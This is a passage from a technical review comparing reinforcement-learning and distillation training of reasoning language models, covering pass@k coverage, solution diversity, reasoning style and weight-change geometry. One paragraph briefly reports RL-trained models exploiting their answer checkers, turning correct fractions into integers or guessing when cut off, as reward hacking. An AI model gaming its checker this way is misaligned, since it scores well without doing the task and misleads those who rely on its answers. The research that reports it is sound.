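The student scored higher than the zero-RL model on every test. But its training text came from a model about 20 times its size that DeepSeek had trained with RL, so the student benefited from that RL too. We also can't tell from single-attempt scores whether the zero-RL model is unable to solve the problems it gets wrong or solves them only occasionally.

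### Measuring what a model can solve at all

Researchers separate these two cases with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the usual procedure is to sample $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

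$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem, then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. Take 10 samples of which 1 is correct. Pass@1 is 1 − 9/10, or 0.1. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers from ten and 126 of them miss the correct one, so pass@5 is 0.5. Putting the estimate $p = 0.1$ into the first formula would give 0.41 instead. That shortcut comes out too low on average.

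One model can have a higher pass@1 than another but a lower pass@256. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha et al., 2025) gives an example with three questions. One model solves them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and another solves each with probability 0.5. The first has the higher pass@1, at 0.60 compared with 0.50. Over 256 attempts, though, the second is practically certain to solve all three, while the first has only a 54% chance of solving its weak question, so the first has a pass@256 of 0.85 and the second has a pass@256 of 1.

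Results at large $k$ need careful interpretation. If none of 256 answers is correct, we can say with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below about 1.2%. Lucky guesses also count as solutions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. On a multiple-choice test, almost any model that varies its answers will score close to 100%.

### Does RL add abilities or only reliability?

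Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare zero-RL models, including SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero-7B, with their base models. The RL-trained models were well ahead at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as $k$ grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. The curves were similar for programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the unit tests. One of the programming models, DeepCoder-14B, was trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, so the pattern isn't limited to zero-RL.

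To see how much guessing contributed in mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to questions that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 questions and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. So most of the base model's rare successes seem to be real solutions.

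Yue and colleagues also saw coverage shrink during a single training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. RL makes a model's answers less varied, which could explain the loss, but raising the sampling temperature to restore variety didn't bring the RL-trained model's coverage back up to the base model's. In another test, they used perplexity to measure how likely the base model was to generate the RL-trained model's answers. These were about as likely as the more typical of the base model's own answers. The test covered only two problems, but it fits their conclusion that RLVR makes a model find solutions more often without giving it new ones.

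The curve for the distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, stayed clearly above those for its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the RL-trained Oat-Zero-7B at every $k$. Since all three models share a base, the difference can be explained by training data but not by size or pretraining. Oat-Zero-7B was trained on a modest set of mathematics problems, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on 800,000 samples from a much stronger model.

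Before testing what in the distillation data matters, Kim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi repeated the RL comparison at a smaller size. On MATH-500, the 1.5B version of Oat-Zero raised the base model's accuracy from 60.6% to 74.2% and left pass@256 at about 97%. Of the 78 questions that the base model had solved 65 to 128 times in 256 attempts, 83% moved above 128, but of the 18 that it had solved only one to four times, three dropped to zero. Kim and colleagues attribute this pattern to the way GRPO handles groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, which give it no training signal. A hard question usually produces a group of wrong answers, while the easier questions in the same batch still change the weights, sometimes in ways that make the model worse at the hard question.

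They then built a distilled model whose training data should contain nothing beyond the student's reach. They took the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset and dropped those that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had failed in all of 256 attempts. QwQ-32B wrote solutions to the rest, and the student trained on up to four correct ones per problem. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%. At large $k$, however, its curve met the base model's and crossed it, and 7 of the 18 hard questions dropped to zero. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did much better. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which gained nothing from a further 256 attempts. (On a 30-problem test, that is a difference of four problems.)

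Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens a model's abilities only when it brings in new knowledge. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because the two students differ in more than knowledge. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained on about 800,000 samples, while the other student trained on at most 30,000, which came from a different teacher and covered easier problems. Also, a teacher's solution to a problem the student can already solve may still use a method the student doesn't know. The experiment does establish that copying a reasoning model's way of working isn't enough to widen coverage.

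It is also close to a fair comparison of the two kinds of training, because Oat-Zero learned from the same MATH problems. With the same base model and problems, both the distilled model and the RL-trained one became more reliable on problems of medium difficulty, but neither could solve more problems in total. Much of the difference that Yue and colleagues found between imitation and RL may therefore be due to differences in how rich the training data was.

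In the same experiments, SFT passed nearly all of the gain from RL on to a second copy of the base model, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a student as a proxy. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on correct answers written by its RL-trained sibling, and its test accuracy rose from 62.6% to 74.2%, close to the sibling's 74.8%. Fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers gave only 63.4%. The researchers infer that RL had led the model to write better answers than any its base could produce. The results don't establish this, because RL could also have picked out the best kinds of answer from those the base model already wrote.

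### The case that RL can extend ability

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that RL first narrows a model's coverage and can later widen it. Their argument starts from logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a token $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$ and advantage $A(v)$, they derive the expected change in the logit from one update:

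$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))\,A(v) - \sum_{u \neq v}\pi(u)\,A(u)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the advantages average out to zero, the bracket reduces to $A(v)$, and the change is proportional to $\pi(v)A(v)$. A rare token therefore barely moves, however good it is.

Suppose a solution can begin with one of three openings. The familiar one has probability 0.60 and leads to a correct answer 80% of the time. A better one has probability 0.02 and always works. A bad one has probability 0.38 and never works. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.3, +0.5 and −0.5, and the updates are proportional to 0.18, 0.01 and −0.19. The familiar opening's update is 18 times as large as the better one's, and the better one's probability falls slightly because the three probabilities must add up to 1. Now suppose the bad opening has disappeared, leaving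 the familiar one with probability 0.98 and the better one with 0.02. The average reward is 0.804, which is more than the familiar opening earns, so the updates are about −0.004 and +0.004, and from here on training raises the probability of the better opening.

This kind of recovery is slow, and it can happen only if the better opening still appears sometimes. At a probability of 0.02, the opening appears in only about 15% of groups of eight. If the first stage pushes that probability much lower, the second stage may never begin. Yao and colleagues cite a complaint in earlier work that many RL experiments stop after a few hundred steps, too soon to reach the second stage.

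Their own experiments mostly test a different remedy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO-N, a variant that uses only the updates from below-average answers. GRPO-N preserves more variety because it never directly raises the probability of the familiar solution.

| | Base model | GRPO | GRPO-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 13.6 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| AIME 2024, pass@256 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
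| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 |

Even ordinary GRPO solves at least as many problems here as the base model at $k = 256$, and on AIME 2024 it solves two more out of 30. On AIME 2025, GRPO-N solves 20 problems and the base model solves 14. These numbers are small, and some of the extra problems could have been solved by guessing, but they are evidence against the idea that RLVR models can solve only what the base model already can. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed depends at least partly on the algorithm.

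Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, make a more direct case, using invented algebra that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. One of their four systems writes numbers in base 7, with letters as digits and FWD or BACK as the sign, so FWD(ad) (+3) plus BACK(ef) (−33) equals BACK(ec) (−30). They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the test problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, RL made 22.6% solvable at least one time in eight. Accuracy on these newly solvable problems averaged about 60%.

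RL can bring a seemingly impossible multi-step task within reach just by making each step more reliable, because the success rates of the steps multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps in a row with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. At 70% per step, it succeeds 17% of the time. Measured accuracy on whole chains tracked the product of the step accuracies, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, RL also made the Llama and Gemma models less accurate on some single steps that they had previously done well.

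These results conflict with those of Yue and colleagues less than the titles suggest. A problem with a 0.24% success rate will usually show no successes in 128 attempts, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 91%. Wang and colleagues count such a problem as beyond the starting model, while under pass@k it counts as within reach if k is large enough. In both accounts, RL works on steps that the model can already take. They differ over whether making a long chain of such steps reliable counts as a new ability. For practical purposes it surely does, because nobody would sample 1,000 answers to a problem if they couldn't check which were right.

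The source of a solution is the more useful distinction when choosing a proxy. An RL-trained model builds its solution from steps that its starting model sometimes took, while a distilled model may have copied its solution from a teacher with far more knowledge. A distilled model can therefore solve hard problems by methods that an RL-trained model of the same size would never try. These experiments were all much smaller than the run that produced R1-Zero, so they are weak evidence about how much RL can improve a very large model.

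### Solutions as clusters and graphs

Two models can also reach the same answer by different routes. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, compared the solutions themselves, using four kinds of model at three sizes:

| Size | Base | Zero-RL | Distilled | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B |
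| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AceReason-Nemotron-7B |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | SimpleRL-Zoo-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AceReason-Nemotron-14B |

Each model wrote 256 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, an easier competition. Matsutani and colleagues separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones and scored the similarity of every pair by the sequences of characters they shared. They then merged similar answers into clusters, stopping when the average similarity between clusters fell below 60 out of 100, and counted each cluster as one distinct solution.

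Distillation increased the number of distinct correct solutions and left a wide range of incorrect ones. RL sharply reduced the number of distinct incorrect solutions, whether it started from the base model or the distilled one. It also reduced the number of distinct correct solutions. The same pattern appeared on programming problems and with another measure of similarity.

Some of this would happen with any training method, because a model that is right more often has more correct answers to sort into clusters and fewer incorrect ones. The informative results go the other way. The RL-trained models had more correct answers than their base models but fewer distinct correct ones. The distilled models made fewer mistakes than their base models but still made them in many different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, RL increased the number of distinct correct solutions. At 14B, RL after distillation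 hardly changed the counts on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, where it hadn't improved accuracy either.

For a closer look, Matsutani and colleagues turned each model's answers to a problem into a graph:

1. They split every answer into sentences.
2. A separate embedding model converted each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together.
3. A clustering algorithm sorted the sentences of all four models into 2,000 groups. Each group is a node. One of them collects complaints that a calculation is getting messy.
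4. Each answer became a path from node to node, and a model's 256 paths together form its graph.

They measured how often the paths visit each node, how many other nodes it connects to, and how often it lies on the shortest route between two others. Ranked from the highest node to the lowest, each quantity $X$ falls roughly exponentially with rank $R$:

$$\log_{10} X(R) = \alpha - \beta R$$

The decay rate $\beta$ indicates how concentrated the reasoning is. RL raised it to about 2.5 times the base model's value, and SFT cut it to about a third. If visits in the base model's graph fell tenfold over 300 ranks, they would fall tenfold over 120 ranks after RL and over about 900 ranks after SFT. The RL-trained model relies mostly on a few kinds of step that it repeats throughout its reasoning, whereas the distilled model uses a wider range.

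The overall shapes of the graphs differ accordingly. The base models' graphs consist of separate communities of nodes with few links between them. RL turns this into a hub with spokes, and distillation turns it into a web without clear communities. At the smallest scale, though, the two kinds of training have similar effects. Both increase the share of loops among groups of four nodes, which Matsutani and colleagues connect with backtracking and checking. The various small patterns end up in nearly the same proportions, so a researcher who only counted loops would find the distilled model a good match for the RL-trained one.

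RL also left how often a model visited each node mostly unchanged, while distillation changed it much more. The zero-RL model's frequencies stayed fairly close to its base model's, and the distilled-then-RL model's stayed close to the distilled model's. An R1-Distill model's writing should therefore be a reasonable guide to the writing of a mixed model such as AceReason-Nemotron, which began as a copy of the R1-Distill model, but a poor guide to that of a zero-RL model of the same size.

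The results held up when Matsutani and colleagues changed the number of nodes, the embedding model and the measure of distance. They also fine-tuned a 1.5B student on a small public dataset with one solution per problem, and it showed the same flattening. But they did not match the RL data with the SFT data. The distilled models also wrote up to 16,000 tokens, while the 1.5B and 7B base and zero-RL models can handle only 4,096. A longer answer has room for more kinds of sentence, which would flatten the curve by itself. This objection applies less to the effect of RL, because the zero-RL models and their bases had the same limit.

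Length limits can lower the scores of distilled models too. Yue and colleagues give a limit of 16,384 tokens for their pass@k curves, but Matsutani and colleagues report that the code behind those curves used 4,096. If the lower limit applied to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, its lead over the base model was probably larger than the published curve shows.

### The style of the reasoning

The two kinds of model differ noticeably in the words they use. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on all 920 solutions, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers, and compared the resulting distilled model with three zero-RL models trained from the same base model.

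| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@8 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 16.8 | 46.9 | 1,148 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-32B | 8,000 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 1,182 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 57,000 | 41.9 | 65.9 | 10,174 |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6 | 71.3 | 7,916 |
| Distilled on R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 13,975 |

Training on just 920 examples was enough to beat all three. This casts some doubt on the claim that distillation helps most by supplying knowledge, because 920 solutions to old competition problems can't contain much knowledge. However, the table stops at eight attempts, so it doesn't show whether the student can solve any problem that its base model would fail to solve in 256.

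DAPO-32B's answers typically stated a plan and then followed it in numbered steps. The student's answers showed hesitation, changes of direction and self-talk, much as R1's do. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" were common in them and nearly absent from those of DAPO-32B and the base model. Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4o count how often answers tried another approach and how often they reflected on their own progress. On AIME 2024, the student's answers averaged 7.9 attempts at another approach and 7.6 reflections on progress, far more than those of the zero-RL models.

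Longer answers tend to have higher counts. The student tried another approach 5.4 times per answer on the easier MATH-500 problems, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that hard problems require more of this behaviour. But its MATH-500 answers averaged only 4,239 tokens. Relative to length, it changed approach more often on the easier problems, about 1.3 times per thousand tokens on MATH-500 compared with 0.6 on AIME 2024.

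To test whether the student's most distinctive words themselves affected its performance, Hu and colleagues prevented it from writing them. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about the same as DAPO-32B's, and both behaviours became roughly 40% less frequent. In some answers the model switched to Chinese to express its doubts, so it had evidently learned something more general than a habit of writing "wait". The test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the decline in these behaviours and how much from having to avoid very common words such as "but" and "me".

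RL alone made R1-Zero use words of reflection far more often. In the small models that Kim and colleagues studied, however, RL made such words rarer and left answers about as long as before. A model's style seems to depend heavily on the starting model and, for models distilled from R1, also on the work of DeepSeek's annotators.

Some quirks do come from RL, specifically from its checkers. Every answer in DAPO-32B's training data was a whole number. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the model worked out a fraction correctly and then replaced it with an integer. It scored 68.0% on MATH-500, below the base model's 70.1%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B sometimes stopped mid-sentence and guessed, at about the length where its training had cut answers off. Hu and colleagues suspect that such guesses had occasionally earned a reward. A distilled model trains on finished solutions and has no checker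 to exploit, so researchers studying reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted) would probably miss these habits if they examined only distilled models.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, describe the structure of reasoning in a way that depends less on vocabulary. They use a language model to convert each chain of thought into a tree of partial solutions and to record the moves between them, labelling each move as calculating, verifying or backtracking. From this they compute, for example, how far a model jumps between successive attempted solutions and how much it keeps exploring after finding the right answer. They report that distilled models inherit their teachers' reasoning behaviour and that RL strengthens whichever behaviour suits the task, such as exploration on tasks that need it.

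Both findings are plausible, but one comes from comparing students with their teachers and the other from following checkpoints of a model during RL. Neither comparison changes the kind of training while keeping the base model and data fixed. The similarity score is also coarse, because it compares the shape of the trees and the frequency of each sequence of moves, but not what the steps contain.

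### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A chain of thought can look sensible and still have little effect on the answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, test this by changing one part of a response while holding the others fixed. A reasoning model's response has a long section of thinking, then a short explanation, then the answer. They replace the thinking or the explanation with random reasoning, or add a hint to the question that favours a wrong answer, and check whether accuracy changes. Ideally, the answer depends on the reasoning and not on the hint.

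On MATH-500, a random explanation reduced R1's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.8%. Random thinking reduced it only to 95.6%, presumably because the intact explanation already contained the important results. The misleading hint had almost no effect. R1 showed the ideal pattern on five of six tasks, while GPT-4, which had no reasoning training, showed it on two. Across a wider range of models, Fu and colleagues found that RLVR brought models closer to the ideal pattern but distillation did not.

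R1 is weak evidence for the effect of RL alone, since it is a mixed model and differs from the distilled models in size and architecture. Fu and colleagues also followed a model during RLVR training. Its causal structure improved steadily, and the improvement correlated closely with a decline in spurious features, which are cues that tend to accompany an answer but have no bearing on it. Following a model through training avoids the differences in size and architecture, but it doesn't show what distillation would have done to the same model.

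If that difference holds in pairs matched for data, it would limit what we can learn from distilled models about faithfulness (whether the written reasoning actually produces the answer). Their results would make RL-trained models look easier to mislead than they are. But the distilled models in these comparisons may just have had the wrong training data for this kind of robustness.

### What written reasoning reveals about the network

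Most of the comparisons share a base model. Very few share training problems.

| Comparison | Same starting model? | Same training problems? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's pair of 32B models | Yes | No |
| Oat-Zero-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in Yue and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Oat-Zero-1.5B and the student of QwQ-32B, in Kim and colleagues | Yes | Nearly |
| Clusters and graphs, in Matsutani and colleagues | Yes, within each size | No |
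| 920 examples and zero-RL, in Hu and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Students and teachers, in Zeng and colleagues | No | No |

The matched comparison covers ability but not style. In the style comparisons, each distilled model differs from its RL-trained counterpart in both its training method and the source of its training text. Researchers could separate these two influences with a student trained on the answers of its own RL-trained sibling, like the one Kim and colleagues made. If the student's graph resembled the sibling's, the flattening that Matsutani and colleagues found would come from R1's writing, not from SFT.

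A perfectly controlled difference in text proves that the two networks differ somewhere inside, because identical networks with the same prompt and sampling settings produce the same range of answers. But it is weak evidence of how much they differ. A small internal change can have a large effect on the text because each token becomes input for the next. A model that is slightly more likely to open with "Okay, so I need to find" may go on to write the entire answer in R1's manner. Yue and colleagues found long chains of thought with plenty of reflection among the base model's correct solutions to the hardest AIME problems. The base model could already produce this behaviour but rarely did, so a student that produces it all the time need not have any new mechanism for it.

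The reasoning graphs don't measure the network's internals any more directly. Matsutani and colleagues used an outside embedding model so that they could place the sentences of all four models in one space. A hub in a graph is a kind of sentence that the model often returns to, and it need not correspond to anything in the network.

Researchers can keep small differences from compounding by giving both models the same text and comparing their predictions token by token. Yue and colleagues did this with a perplexity test on a base model and its RL-trained version. Running the test on a distilled model and an RL-trained model from the same base would show whether they disagree throughout a solution or only at the few places where one of them would have written "Wait".

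## How much does each kind of training change the network?

Researchers who have a model's weights from before and after training can measure the change directly by subtracting the old weights from the new. In most such measurements, RLVR changes a network much less than SFT does. If so, a distilled model would be further from the base model than the RL-trained model it stands in for. But most of these comparisons also used a much higher learning rate (the setting that scales every update) for SFT, and that alone has a large effect on the size of the change.

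### Measuring a change in the weights

The simplest measure is update sparsity, the share of weights that are the same before and after training. It depends on how precisely a computer stores them. Most open models use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The gap is about 0.00012 near 0.02 and about 0.000008 near 0.001. Suppose training adds 0.00003 to one weight of each size. The larger weight rounds back to its old value and counts as unchanged, while the smaller one moves by about four steps. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, count a weight as unchanged if its old value $w$ and new value $\hat{w}$ satisfy

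$$|\hat{w}-w| \le 10^{-3}\max(|w|,|\hat{w}|)$$

which, for two numbers stored in bf16, means that they are identical.

Two other measures describe a weight matrix as a whole. A two-by-two matrix turns every arrow on a page into another arrow. The tips of all arrows of length 1 form a circle, and the matrix turns that circle into an ellipse. The ellipse's long axis points in the direction of the matrix's largest outputs, and the half-lengths of the two axes are the matrix's singular values. Training can turn this ellipse, change its proportions, or both. Rotation is the angle by which the long axis turns.

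Real weight matrices have thousands of axes, so researchers take only the few hundred longest. They measure the angles between the subspace these axes span before training and the one they span after. They do the same for the input directions that the matrix stretches most.

Spectral drift is the relative change in the lengths of the axes:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\lVert \sigma(W_{\text{new}}) - \sigma(W_{\text{old}})\rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma(W_{\text{old}})\rVert_2}$$

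where $\sigma(W)$ lists the singular values from largest to smallest. If half-axes of 3 and 1 become 3.003 and 1.001, the drift is 0.00316 / 3.16, or 0.001. An ellipse that turns without changing shape has no drift at all, so the two measures need not agree.

### Three kinds of training on Qwen3-8B

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, applied all three measures to one family of models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on reasoning text from the Olmo 3 project, then started two separate runs from the resulting checkpoint, one using RLVR and the other using on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B. Both runs used the same mathematics problems. The rotations come from one representative layer.

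| | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation | above 10° | about 1° | below 0.5° |
| Spectral drift, order of magnitude | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Measured from | Base model | SFT checkpoint | SFT checkpoint |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Training steps | 5,375 | 299 | 1,023 |

On-policy distillation left between 48.6% and 57.1% of the weights unchanged as Shen and colleagues varied the sizes of the student and teacher, the teacher's architecture and the subject matter.

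The SFT column can't be fairly compared with the other two because SFT ran at up to ten times the learning rate and for about five times as many steps as RLVR. SFT also had to turn a base model into a reasoning model, while the later runs refined a model that could already reason at length. On-policy distillation and RLVR are easier to compare because they used the same starting model, problems and learning rate. On-policy distillation changed more weights in fewer steps, though with smaller batches, so a teacher's token-by-token scores may change a network more than right-or-wrong rewards do.

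Shen and colleagues also checked which weights had visibly changed. The smallest 30% of weights accounted for 32% of the changes after SFT, 54% after on-policy distillation and 73% after RLVR. RLVR seems to act mainly on small weights, but rounding could produce the same pattern. We infer from these figures that RLVR visibly changed roughly two-thirds of the small weights and a tenth of the others, which is about what we would expect if updates of similar size reached every weight and rounding erased most of those on the larger ones. The SFT share could hardly have exceeded 32%, because SFT changed 93% of all the weights in these matrices.

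### Why RL might leave most weights alone

Published models show the same contrast. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept only 2.8% of its base model's weights, according to Zhu and colleagues, while the RL-trained models they examined kept between 36% and 92% of the weights they had started with. They explain the difference in three steps:

1. In on-policy training, a single update changes the model's predictions only slightly. If the KL divergence between the predictions before and after an update is at most $K$, the size of the weight change is at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is a lower bound on how sharply the predictions respond to the weights being updated.
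2. A small update can barely turn a pretrained matrix. The sine of the rotation is at most the size of the update divided by the gap between the last singular value inside the subspace and the first one outside it. A long, thin ellipse therefore needs a big push to turn, while one that is almost a circle turns easily.
3. Rounding to bf16 then hides the smallest changes, so an update that touched many weights looks as if it had touched few.

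The bounds in the first two steps apply to a single update. Thousands of small updates in the same direction could add up to a large change, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a whole RL run will change the network only slightly.

Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but used different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. For one matrix in the middle of the network, the average was 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. They then rotated some matrices in Qwen3-4B-Base so that the rotations cancelled out and the model's outputs stayed the same. After RL, the changed weights in the rotated layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance, while the overlap in the unrotated layers stayed high.

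Zhu and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the pretrained network steers RL towards particular weights. The experiment shows that the starting weights matter a great deal. But rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small, and therefore which updates are lost to rounding, so either steering or rounding could explain this result.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments with frozen weights avoid this problem. RL learned slowly when they let it update only the half of the weights that contribute most to each matrix's main directions. When they instead let it update the other half plus the small weights in the first half, about 70% of the network in total, it closely followed ordinary RL and reached similar accuracy. RL therefore seems to depend little on changes to the main directions, whatever the storage format. The sparsity is less robust, since it largely disappeared when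 they raised the learning rate enough to push more updates past the rounding threshold.

### An RL run that changed most of the weights

In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much several kinds of training changed the same 1.5B model. Every run in the table except the first started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The table gives the size of each change relative to the size of the original weights. DeepScaleR and JustRL were both trained with GRPO.

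| Training | Size of change | Weights unchanged | Spectral drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation of R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.9% | 3.1% | 0.030 |
| RLVR, giving DeepScaleR | 0.07% | 77.9% | 0.00002 |
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 0.83% | 26.6% | 0.00018 |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.05% | 83.0% | 0.00001 |
| RLVR, giving JustRL | 0.50% | 34.7% | 0.0020 |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 0.72% | 29.0% | 0.00014 |
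| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 0.12% | 69.8% | 0.00004 |

JustRL is an exception. RLVR changed almost as many weights as SFT on JustRL's answers did, and produced 14 times as much spectral drift. Yu and colleagues call the checkpoint atypical and don't explain it. One exception doesn't overturn the trend, but it means researchers can't assume an RL-trained model is close to its starting point without measuring the distance.

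The measurements also depend on how the weights are compared. Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8% of DeepScaleR's weights were unchanged, while Yu and colleagues report 77.9%. DeepScaleR's developers published it in a 32-bit format, and Yu and colleagues rounded it to bf16 before comparing. Without that rounding, many changes too small for bf16 would have counted, which probably explains the lower figure.

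The first row is the most useful for choosing a proxy. Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B changed its weights about 165 times as much as the later RL that produced DeepScaleR. The weights of a mixed model like DeepScaleR are therefore almost the same as those of the distilled model it came from. This fits the similarity that Matsutani and colleagues found in the writing of such pairs, and it makes R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B a natural proxy for DeepScaleR. Imitation itself does not explain all of the change from distillation. SFT on DeepScaleR's answers to about 17,000 problems changed the weights by less than 1%, so the amount and kind of text matter too.

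Yu and colleagues then tested whether a small part of the weight change is enough to produce the improvement. They decomposed the change to each attention and feed-forward matrix into its own singular directions, kept the strongest 1%, scaled the result up to the original overall size, and added it to the starting model. The starting model scored 29.2% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR raised this to 39.4% with the full change and 41.5% with the reduced one. SFT on DeepScaleR's answers reached 38.3% with the full change but only 1.7% with the reduced one.

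The enlargement may have contributed to the collapse. The SFT change was already 17 times as large, and because it was spread over more directions, the surviving ones had to be enlarged by a larger factor. A similar experiment by Shen and colleagues doesn't have this problem. A fifth of the way through training, they found the 16 strongest directions of the change so far in each matrix and restricted further updates to those input directions. On-policy distillation kept improving as before, while SFT did worse. This suggests that on-policy distillation can improve the model through a small number of directions that appear early.

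### Data source, loss or learning rate?

A natural explanation for these results is that on-policy training changes the network little because the model learns from text it was already likely to write. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* tests this idea with its matched comparison of off-policy and on-policy distillation. Llama and Qwen students with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters learned medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks from teachers in the same family. The loss was either the reverse KL divergence or the forward KL divergence, which is weighted by the teacher's probabilities, as the SFT loss effectively is.

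Averaged over the three tasks, the Llama results hardly depended on whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. Between 85% and 90% of the weights stayed unchanged at a learning rate of 0.00001, and between 52% and 60% did at 0.00005, by a looser standard than exact equality in bf16. In every matched pair, training on the teacher's text left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own. Forgetting also increased with the learning rate. The average score on seven unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

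The direction of the loss mattered more for accuracy. Students trained with the forward KL loss reached 71% to 73% under all conditions, while those trained with the reverse KL loss ranged from 35% to 72%. However, students that had trained on their own answers did 10% to 15% better on a harder version of Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. This advantage was no longer reliable after further training with RLVR.

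These runs were short, at 150 steps, and mostly used answers of around 100 tokens. They also compared two forms of distillation rather than distillation with RL. They still weaken the case that on-policy data explains sparse updates, because Shen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for their on-policy runs.

Another candidate is how GRPO scores answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, studied LoRA, which saves memory during training by freezing the original weight matrices and learning a small matrix to add to each one. They measured how evenly the added matrix spread its strength over its 16 available directions. GRPO concentrated the strength in fewer directions as training went on, at every learning rate they tried. SFT spread it more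 evenly at moderate learning rates.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues built two methods that lie between SFT and GRPO. The first, SFT on correct answers that the model itself had written, behaved like ordinary SFT. The second used the same pool of answers but subtracted the group's average reward from each reward, which trained the model away from wrong answers, and it behaved like GRPO. In these experiments, the difference came from the subtraction rather than the source of the text.

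Liu and colleagues also found that, at small learning rates, the directions of the added matrix turned faster under GRPO than under SFT. This need not contradict the small rotations that Shen and colleagues measured in the weight matrix after RLVR, because the directions of a small update can turn a lot while those of the much larger matrix it is added to barely turn.

### How far activations and predictions move

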